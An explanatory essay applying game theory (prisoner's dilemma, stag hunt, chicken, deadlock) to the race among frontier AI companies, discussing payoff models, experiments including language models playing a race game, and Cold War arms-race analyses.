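# Which game are frontier AI developers playing? The evidence for prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

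## Which comparisons separate the three games?

A small group of companies trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them. During 2026 the leaders of several of these companies began publicly asking for their race to slow down. On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost from the news outlet Axios, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to help develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

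Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain why AI companies that say they want to slow down keep going. The usual explanation is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the main alternatives are stag hunt and chicken. Saying that the companies are in one of these games is a claim about what they prefer, so evidence can count for or against it. That evidence can come from what leaders say about risk, how companies react to a rival's launch, what they promise to do if others do the same, which laws they lobby for, and what they do when a rival pauses.

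### The choice and its four payoffs

In all three games a developer chooses between restraint and racing. Restraint means delaying or limiting training or release for the sake of safety, at some competitive disadvantage. Racing means training or releasing as fast as competition rewards, with less safety work. Anthropic chose restraint in November 2026, when it moved pretraining of its next flagship model, the long and expensive first stage of training, from that month to January. Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

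Two options are enough to show what the argument is about, but they simplify the choices developers face. Anthropic kept smaller internal research going during its delay, and in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early analysis written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield conceded that cooperation comes in degrees.

When two developers can each race or restrain, there are four possible outcomes, and a developer's payoff from each has a conventional letter. T (temptation) is the payoff from racing while the rival restrains, R (reward) is the payoff when both restrain, P (punishment) when both race, and S (sucker) when the developer restrains and the rival races. A payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including revenue, reputation, the chance of a catastrophe, and who ends up in control of the technology. Only the order of the four payoffs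 matters for telling the games apart, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note about their own matrices in *Against racing to AGI*.

### Four matrices

In the tables below, 4 is a developer's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell belongs to developer A, the second to developer B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

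If A is sure that B will restrain, A races, because racing gives it 4 and restraint gives it 3. If A is sure that B will race, A still races, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 1. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. The payoff order is T > R > P > S.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
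| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In this game R is larger than T, so a developer that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too. It still races if it expects the rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, but both developers prefer mutual restraint.

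| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, because the one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worse. The payoff order is T > R > S > P, so a developer in this game does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
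| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, each developer races whatever it expects of the other. In deadlock, however, both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so P is larger than R. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose each round between safe and unsafe development. The payoffs were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which the experimenters identify as a deadlock. A dilemma appeared only once they counted the risk that builds up over many rounds. Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points in total, and two who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of disaster exceeds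 about 13%.

### Three comparisons

Each of the last three matrices comes from the prisoner's dilemma by swapping two neighbours in the order T, R, P, S. Swap T and R and the result is a stag hunt. Swapping P and S gives chicken, and swapping R and P gives deadlock. So three comparisons do the work:

| | Reply to restraint (R against T) | Reply to racing (P against S) | Both restrain or both race (R against P) |
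|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race (T > R) | Race (P > S) | Both restrain (R > P) |
| Stag hunt | Restrain (R > T) | Race (P > S) | Both restrain (R > P) |
| Chicken | Race (T > R) | Restrain (S > P) | Both restrain (R > P) |
| Deadlock | Race (T > R) | Race (P > S) | Both race (P > R) |

This assumes that a developer prefers its rival to show restraint, whatever it does itself. Under that assumption, only one other pattern is possible, R > T together with S > P, which game theorists call harmony. Restraint is then the best reply to anything the rival does, so a developer would slow down even if its rival did not.

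Most descriptions of the AI race cover two of the comparisons and leave out R against T. At the end of July 2026, Axios described the American developers as caught in a classic prisoner's dilemma, in a report that 凤凰网 relayed in Chinese in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026). The report's reasons were that AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, and that any company slowing down alone risked defeat. Those reasons amount to R > P and P > S, which also hold in a stag hunt.

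Rodriguez (2026), *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, leaves the same gap. She explains that a company which holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals week by week, so that "none of them wants to slow down first". That is good reason to think P exceeds S, but it doesn't show what a developer would do if it knew that the others had stopped. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the poor prospects for a slowdown to competing incentives, a phrase that fits at least three of the four games.

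### What hangs on the answer

The remedies differ, and a remedy for one game can fail or backfire in another. Askell and her co-authors give a rule that makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint is then the better choice when

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P.

With the numbers from the stag hunt matrix, the condition becomes *p* > ½, so a developer will restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to restrain. The two developers therefore need assurance, such as inspections, shared information or anything else that raises *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma matrix, racing scores one point more than restraint at every value of *p*, so assurance doesn't help. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make restraint the best reply to either choice, and both developers have reason to welcome it because it moves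 them from 2 points each to 3. In deadlock, a large enough penalty would also change what they do, but it would move them from 3 points each to 2, so they would have no reason to agree to it and an outsider would have to impose it.

Chicken reverses the stag hunt condition, to *p* < ½. The surer a developer is that its rival will hold back, the more it gains by racing, which is why Askell and colleagues warn that trust can reduce cooperation in games of this type. The players need to agree on who yields, or find a way to take turns. A unilateral pledge of restraint, which would reassure a partner in a stag hunt, gives a rival in chicken a reason to race.

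Companies that compete repeatedly can penalize each other without a government. The threat of retaliation lowers the value of exploiting a rival today, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues note. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the race has an end point, after which rivals could no longer retaliate.

### Where the published payoffs come from

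Published analyses disagree about which game developers are playing, and most assume the payoffs instead of measuring them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on game theory, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. That is reasonable for test cases, but it isn't evidence about any company. Askell and colleagues (2019) were more careful and left open whether an AI race would be a collective action problem.

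The fullest model comes from the research institute RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries, with the United States and China in mind, so applying the model to companies is already a step beyond it. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The country that arrives first gets A and the other gets B. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra risk. In the letters used here:

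- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − *c*
- S = *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c*

R − P equals *c*, which is positive by assumption. P − S equals (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the expected gain from speeding up, which is positive whenever arriving first is worth more than arriving second. These assumptions fix two of the three comparisons, leaving only T against R open. T is larger if the gain from speeding up exceeds *c*; otherwise R is larger. If A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. With *c* = 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, though their report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma.

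They also assume that the race ends once one side has AGI, leaving nobody to retaliate. In their repeated version, the threat of retaliation is therefore strong only while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and only if steady development has a higher payoff than mutual acceleration until then. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), again starts the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this time with mutual sabotage as the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible after Root adds cumulative existential risks to the model.

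*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses a similar argument to reach the opposite headline conclusion. Its author, who teaches philosophy, intends it to cover Anthropic and OpenAI as well as the two countries. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens, so R = 0. A side that builds alone wins W with probability 1 − *q* and suffers a catastrophe worth D, a large negative number, with probability *q*, so T = (1 − *q*)W + *q*D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and losing is as bad as winning is good. T exceeds R only when *q* is below W/(W + |D|). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%; for someone who thinks they are equal in size, it is 50%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it, so which game the sides are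 playing depends on what each believes about the risk.

The two headline conclusions conflict more than the models behind them do. Each model can produce either game, depending on a guess about how large one danger is relative to one prize.

Both models share a more doubtful assumption, that a single racer creates all the danger and a second adds none. Holding back while a rival races therefore doesn't make anyone safer, so P must exceed S, which rules out chicken. Abraham and colleagues discuss chicken in an appendix, where they call it unrealistic because it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. But they also list, as a possible extension, a version in which two accelerating countries create more risk than one, which they do not work out. If A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25 still, and the cost is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, the game becomes chicken,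 with T = 7, R = 6, S = 3 and P = 2.

Both models also assume that developers lose nothing when they all hold back. A company with investors to satisfy and data centres to pay for might lose something by waiting, and if it loses more from the delay than it gains from the added safety, R falls below P and the game is deadlock. The LessWrong author describes a similar case in a footnote, where deadlock appears at low probabilities of catastrophe if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that defenders of the prisoner's dilemma overrate the benefits of racing and underrate its risks, so that racing is not in a racer's own interest.

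The two sides also need not have the same payoffs. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint's model includes a capability gap between the players and has four outcomes. In one, both pause, and in another, both race. A third resembles a stag hunt, in which both players would like to pause but fear being exploited. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In that case the two have different best replies, so an analyst has to make the three comparisons separately for each developer.

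## Why can payoffs not be read directly from behaviour?

A developer's choice to race reflects its guess about what other developers will do as well as its own preferences. The plainest evidence about developers' payoffs is that they race, releasing one flagship model after another even while some of their leaders ask for a slowdown. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. The inference is safe when people know what each option will bring them, but much less safe when the result depends on what somebody else does.

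### Mutual racing fits several games

Two developers that are both racing could be in a prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, or a stag hunt where each expects the other to race. They could also be in chicken, if each wrongly expects the other to yield. Of the games described so far, mutual racing rules out only harmony.

How much trust a stag hunt needs follows from the rule that Askell and her co-authors gave. If a developer thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p*, the expected payoff from restraint minus the expected payoff from racing is

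*p*(R − T) − (1 − *p*)(P − S).

R − T is what the developer gains by matching a rival that restrains, and P − S is what it loses by restraining alone. Restraint is the better choice when the whole expression is positive, which in a stag hunt means

*p* > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. A developer with these payoffs prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it still races if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back.

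The stag hunt matrix in the previous section had S = 1 and a threshold of one half. Lowering S to 0 keeps the payoffs in the same order, so the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold rises to two thirds. If being left behind would ruin the company, S might be −7 and the threshold 90%. Having more rivals also makes restraint harder. If a developer needs four others to hold back and gives each an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold. Several nervous companies in a stag hunt can therefore behave for years just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, although assurance would end the race only in the stag hunt.

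### Restraint can mislead too

Two developers that both hold back may be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so their restraint does not show that they are in a stag hunt. Let T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and suppose each developer restrains until the other races, then races for ever. Let *δ* be the weight that a developer gives to the next period relative to the present one. It is lower for an impatient company and for one that thinks the race may soon be over.

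A developer that keeps to the arrangement gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, worth T + *δ*P/(1 − *δ*). Keeping to it is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is one half with these numbers.

Above that level, the repeated game has the payoff order of a stag hunt. Suppose *δ* = 0.75 and each developer either reciprocates, as just described, or always races. Averaged over time with the same weights, two reciprocators get 3 each and two racers get 2 each. A racer that meets a reciprocator gets 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, and the reciprocator gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75. Reciprocating is now the best reply to a reciprocator, and it has the higher expected payoff if the chance of meeting one is above one third.

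Developers hold back for different reasons in a stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A developer in a stag hunt doesn't want to race alone, so it would hold back even if nobody could catch it cheating. A developer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma holds back because it fears retaliation. It would train in secret if it could, and it would stop cooperating near the end of the race. If it came to believe the current period had a 60% chance of being the last, *δ* could be no higher than 0.4, and the arrangement would collapse. Observers could not have predicted this from earlier years of cooperation.

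### Choices mix preferences with beliefs

The economist Charles Manski describes the general version of this problem in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), where he argues that one set of observed choices often fits many combinations of preferences and expectations. His clearest example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as a sign that people care about fairness.

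Manski imagines six types of proposer. Some care only about their own money, and others care equally about both players' money. Each kind holds one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With 12 dollars to divide, his formulas give these best offers:

| | Chance rises from ½ to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | Chance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | Chance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $12 |
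|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about own money | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Cares about both | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish, so an even split doesn't reveal whether the one offering it is selfish. Racing is similarly ambiguous for AI companies. A developer may race because it wants to win alone, or because it would gladly stop but expects to be the only one stopping.

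Economists usually deal with this difficulty by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski thinks this assumption is generally "hopelessly optimistic", since a person who forms an expectation has the same incomplete data as the economist. He also shows how a wrong assumption about beliefs can lead to a wrong conclusion about preferences. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that students don't care about earnings. An analyst who assumes that AI executives believe each other's calls for restraint can make the same error. He will read their continued racing as proof that the calls were insincere, when the executives may simply not have believed one another.

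Manski proposes measuring beliefs by asking people for probabilities and combining their answers with their choices. For the games here, it would be useful to know how likely an executive thinks it is that a named rival will hold back. The risk estimates that executives publish don't give this probability, and usually concern catastrophe.

Choices alone are sometimes enough to recover both preferences and subjective expectations. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) do this with a model of decisions over time, which they apply to women's decisions about paid work, using a long-running American household survey. But their method starts from how often people in a given situation choose each option, so it needs many comparable choices. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, each of which makes a few large decisions a year. The expectations in An, Hu and Xiao's model also concern how a person's circumstances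 will change, which is simpler than what a rival will do.

### One game can have several outcomes

Economists have tried to estimate the payoffs of competing firms since around 1990, typically from decisions such as whether to enter a market. *Empirical models of discrete games* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) extended the standard statistical model of one person's choice to several players. With several players, the equations that link payoffs to decisions depend on the researcher's assumptions about the structure of the game and how the players settle on an outcome.

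What we can infer from AI developers' behaviour depends on those assumptions. Suppose two developers in a stag hunt choose in turn, and the second can see what the first has done. The first knows that the second will match restraint, so it restrains, and both get their best outcome. Observed racing would then be evidence against a stag hunt, but it wouldn't be if they chose at the same time or couldn't see inside each other's data centres.

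Simultaneous choice also allows multiple equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, and a stag hunt has two without any randomizing, mutual restraint and mutual racing. In *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, Tamer (2003) calls such a model incomplete because it predicts more than one outcome for the same circumstances. Economists had often added simplifying assumptions to remove this ambiguity. An analyst could assume, for example, that players always reach the equilibrium they both like best. Mutual racing would then rule out a stag hunt, but only because the analyst had assumed that players in a stag hunt never race out of distrust.

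Ignoring multiple equilibria leads to misspecified models, but their presence doesn't make estimation hopeless and can even help to identify a model, according to de Paula in *Econometric analysis of games with multiple equilibria*. It might help in the case of AI if the same companies moved from mutual racing to mutual restraint while risks, revenues and laws stayed the same. A one-off prisoner's dilemma could not explain that change, but a shift in trust within a stag hunt could. Ciliberto and Tamer (2003) were more cautious in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*. They made no assumption about which equilibrium the airlines would reach, and inferred a class of models that fits the data instead of a single model. The evidence on AI companies may likewise support only a set of games.

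Other economists look for situations that remove the ambiguity. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, studied contractors deciding whether to bid on highway projects. Their approach needs a factor that affects one firm's payoff but not its rival's. It also needs cases so extreme that one firm's choice is practically certain, so that the rival is responding to a known action. A case where an AI developer has to stop for internal reasons, such as a security failure, comes close to meeting both requirements. Its rivals didn't cause the stop, and once they have verified it, they can respond without guessing what the developer will do.

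### Racing and having reason to race

All of this assumes that developers understand their own interests. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, questions that in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She argues that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that going fast is their best selfish move. She imagines chess champions playing hard against each other at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which makes playing chess a bad strategy. In her main image, rival cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

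So each developer has two sets of payoffs, the ones it thinks it faces and the ones it would actually get. The LessWrong model from the previous section shows how far they can diverge. Suppose a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is below 10% and in a stag hunt when it is above. If it estimates the risk at 5%, it will race regardless of what it expects its rival to do. If the real risk is 30%, its actual payoffs are those of a stag hunt, and it is making a mistake.

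Only the payoffs a developer believes it faces can be inferred from its behaviour, and those are the ones that matter for predicting what it does. Grace is concerned with whether that behaviour is justified. Companies cite the importance of winning as a reason to impose risks on other people and give up on coordination, but that reason holds only if the actual incentives are those of a race. Her distinction between believed and actual payoffs also adds a remedy that the matrices leave out. If a developer races because it underestimates the danger, better evidence could change its choice without any inspection or penalty.

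### Races with known payoffs

Experimenters set the payoffs themselves, so they can check what an observer could have inferred from the players' behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a game in which each round, taken on its own, is a deadlock. People were paired online, and each played a technology company. In every round both players chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Unsafe choices built up a risk of a setback. Only winners, including tied ones, faced this risk, and they lost everything they had earned if the setback occurred. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.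 The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

If players had only two plans, always Safe and always Unsafe, the experimenters' formulas would give the expected totals below. The last column shows the share of actual choices that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed for Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None is enough | 64% |
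| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

No group played a prisoner's dilemma, which would need a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%. In the group with a 90% risk, Safe was the better plan for any player who thought the other had more than a 3% chance of playing Safe. Yet people there chose Unsafe as often as in the group where that threshold was 68%. A reader could not work out from the last column which game each group was in. Even the gap between 64% and 56% may have another cause, because the experimenters recruited the 10% group later and 69% of it was South African, against 23% of the 60% group.

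However, the players weren't limited to two plans, which affects the classification. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once and then copies the rival finishes half a step ahead and wins at very little risk. This plan means that always playing Safe is no longer a best reply to itself in any of the three groups. A table that gives AI companies only the options "race" and "restrain" may likewise omit a less risky way to cheat, such as keeping to an agreement in everything except one small programme.

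Players' choices depended most clearly on what their opponent had just done. In the simpler version of the regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is barely significant, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. Both findings are exploratory. The experimenters had preregistered two other predictions, that a 90% risk would produce more safe play than a 60% risk and that a player's general taste for risk would matter, but the data supported neither.

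In any single round, Unsafe earned more whatever the opponent did, but players still answered Safe with Safe. An observer who inferred from this that R exceeded T in each round would have been wrong, and anyone who studies AI companies could make the same mistake. The players may have been thinking of the whole race, returning a favour or copying their opponents. Their beliefs might have shown which explanation was right, but the experimenters asked what players had expected of their opponents only afterwards and in free text, and the regressions don't use the answers.

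Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that included both of the original experimenters, had seven language models play the same race. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 420 sequences of play from the models with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models also kept to a narrow set of patterns. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared among the people, but every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of only two.

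GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its choices followed a different pattern. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe nearly always when the risk was low and nearly never when it was high. Because it was playing against a copy of itself, both sides changed together, so its figure of 43% looks like reciprocity even though both were responding to the risk. Two AI companies that speed up in the same month may likewise be responding to the same cheap chips or the same customers rather than to each other.

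These results are not evidence about the companies that built the models, and it isn't certain that the models understood the game. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Play also depended heavily on instructions. The models tested for this played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that their executive was very willing to take risks than when told that the executive was very unwilling.

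Role-playing games are closer to the real setting but lack known payoffs. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the impressions of three senior facilitators who had run 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Players often reached international agreements, which often came under strain. That would happen in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with too little trust. The designers built the game mainly for teaching and didn't set each team's payoffs, so the sessions can't show which of the two the players faced.

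### What each game predicts

Better evidence comes from situations in which a developer would act differently depending on the game it is playing. The table shows the predicted behaviour in each game for a single period, assuming the developer understands its payoffs and is sure what its rival has done.

| Evidence | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk estimates | Racing together is worse than waiting together, but racing alone is worth the risk | Even racing alone is too dangerous to be worth it | Two racers are far more dangerous than one | The danger is small beside the cost of waiting |
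| Rival launches a model | Speeds up | Speeds up | Slows down | Speeds up |
| Conditional commitment | Will sign, but keeps it only under threat of a penalty | Will sign, and keeps it once it trusts the rival | Would rather commit itself to racing, so that the rival yields | Signs only if it expects the condition to fail |
| Binding rules for all | Supports them, with penalties | Supports them, and mainly needs verification | Supports them if it fears that neither side will yield | Opposes them |
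| Rival pauses | Races on | Pauses too | Races on | Races on |

A developer's response to a rival's launch is evidence of whether it prefers racing too (P) to holding back alone (S). Chicken is the only one of the four games in which it should slow down, so a company that speeds up is probably not playing chicken, but it could be playing any of the others. The response to a rival's pause is evidence of whether the developer prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T), and only in the stag hunt does it prefer mutual restraint. Lobbying bears on whether it prefers mutual restraint (R) to mutual racing (P), and only in deadlock does it prefer mutual racing.

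A rival's pause is so informative because the developer no longer has to guess what the rival will do. In the threshold formula, *p* becomes 1, the term with P and S disappears, and the developer's choice depends only on R and T. This holds only if the developer can verify the pause and expects it to last, and if no third company is still racing. If Anthropic paused, OpenAI would still not know what Google DeepMind would do. The prediction for launches has a similar weakness, since a company that releases a model a week after its rival may have set the date months earlier.

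The bottom row of the table is less clear when the game is repeated, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma will also match a pause if it fears retaliation and the end of the race seems far enough away. Statements and pledges are weak evidence because they are easy to make. A company in any of the four games may describe large risks or sign an agreement to please customers, employees or regulators.

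### How much one observation is worth

Bayes' rule quantifies the difference between evidence that is easy to produce and evidence that requires a sacrifice. The following example assumes even odds between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma and ignores the other games. Its probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose a developer signs a pledge to slow down if its rivals do. Say it would do this with probability 0.8 in a stag hunt, because it wants the deal, and with probability 0.7 in a prisoner's dilemma, because it hopes that its rivals will believe it. The probability of a stag hunt rises from 50% to

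0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%.

Now suppose instead that a rival pauses, and that the developer verifies this and pauses too. Say it would do so with probability 0.5 in a stag hunt and 0.05 in a prisoner's dilemma. The probability of a stag hunt becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%.

A matched pause is less likely than a pledge in both games, but it is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely in one game as in the other, while a pledge is only 1.14 times as likely. About seventeen independent pledges would shift the odds as much as one matched pause, and several pledges from the same company are hardly independent.

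With the same numbers, failing to match a pause is much weaker evidence than matching one. If the rival pauses and the developer carries on, the probability of a stag hunt falls from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. A company that would like a joint pause may still carry on because it doubts that the pause will last or worries about a third competitor.

The result for the matched pause depends heavily on the 0.05, which assumes that a developer in a prisoner's dilemma has little reason to fear retaliation. A developer that expects to face the same rivals for years might match a pause with probability 0.3, and the same observation would then raise the probability of a stag hunt only to about 63%.

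## How has the game been identified in other rivalries?

For decades, political scientists and economists described nuclear powers and polluting countries as players in a prisoner's dilemma, and rival laboratories as competitors in a winner-take-all race. Some of them then looked for evidence by asking politicians to rank the outcomes, searching diplomatic records, comparing the policies of different countries, and measuring the research that competing laboratories produced.

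### Asking politicians what they want

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Scott Plous, a psychologist then at Stanford, checked the prisoner's dilemma model of the US-Soviet arms race against survey answers from the US Senate. He could not survey Soviet politicians, so he used stand-ins for the Soviet elite. He also reviewed both governments' public declarations.

Plous concluded that the superpowers were in what he called a perceptual dilemma, which *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) defines by three conditions. Both sides most prefer mutual arms reductions, both most want to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes the other would most prefer to arm alone.

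In the letters used for AI developers, R is at the top of each side's ranking and S is at the bottom, with T and P somewhere in between. That is a stag hunt. The dilemma comes from the ranking that each side attributes to the other. Here is one example that meets the definition, with 4 as the best outcome:

| Outcome for one superpower | Its own ranking | The ranking its rival attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
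| Both disarm (R) | 4 | 3 |
| It alone arms (T) | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm (P) | 2 | 2 |
| It alone disarms (S) | 1 | 1 |

A superpower that believes the payoffs in the last column expects its rival to arm whatever it does. The superpower would then get 2 by arming and 1 by disarming, so it arms. The rival sees the new missiles and takes them as proof that it was right to arm.

An ordinary stag hunt can also end in mutual arming. Each side knows that the other would like to disarm and is unsure only whether it will take the risk, so a credible announcement may be enough to get both to disarm. In a perceptual dilemma, an announcement does little because each side thinks the other would gain by breaking its word. Each side's belief about its rival's preferences has to change, and Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives to change it.

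The time limit matters because it caps the loss. If the numbers in the table are points, a superpower that disarms for one period loses one point, P − S, because its rival is still arming. It then goes back to arming unless the rival has followed. If the rival does follow, the first superpower gains two points, R − P, in every later period, or 20 points over ten periods. The attempt is therefore worth making if the chance of being followed is above 5%. If disarming alone might be fatal, and S is −7 instead of 1, the initial loss is nine points and the chance has to be above 45%.

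If two sides start by arming and each simply copies the other's last move, both will keep arming forever. Plous (1987) experimentally compared a matching strategy of this kind with one that began with unconditional cooperation and only then switched to matching.

The surveys could show a perceptual dilemma even if none existed. Politicians have reason to say that they favour mutual disarmament, because otherwise they would have to admit that they want to arm while the other side disarms. They have no such reason to describe their opponents favourably. If the superpowers had been in a true prisoner's dilemma, and politicians on each side had described their own preferences too favourably and their opponents' accurately, their answers would have matched Plous's prediction. Public declarations have the same bias, probably more strongly.

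Plous partly deals with this in the 1993 article by asking outsiders. Members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders, and Plous counts their answers as further evidence for the perceptual dilemma. Vanity is less of a problem here because these politicians were not describing themselves. However, they had no special knowledge of what Soviet leaders wanted, and both their countries were more closely aligned with the United States than with the Soviet Union. The surveys are good evidence that a side's ranking could differ from its reputation, but weaker evidence of what the Soviet leadership would have done if it had been sure of American disarmament.

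### Reading the record of past crises

Historians can sometimes see what governments told each other in private, which a survey can't show. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing used such material in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), which compares theories of bargaining, games and decision-making with the history of international crises. In a crisis, a state can stand firm or give way. If both give way, they compromise (R), and if both stand firm, the result may be war (P). If only one stands firm, it wins the dispute (T) and the other loses (S). Snyder and Diesing worked out how each government ranked these outcomes and identified the game from the two rankings.

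They found that some crises resembled chicken, others resembled a prisoner's dilemma, and in some the two governments ranked the outcomes differently. They named one game of this last kind "called bluff". One state has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and would rather fight than yield, while the other has the payoffs of chicken and would rather yield than fight. If both know this, the second state backs down. But if the second state mistakes the first for another chicken player, it may stand firm in the hope that the first will yield, and they end up in the war that the second state most wanted to avoid.

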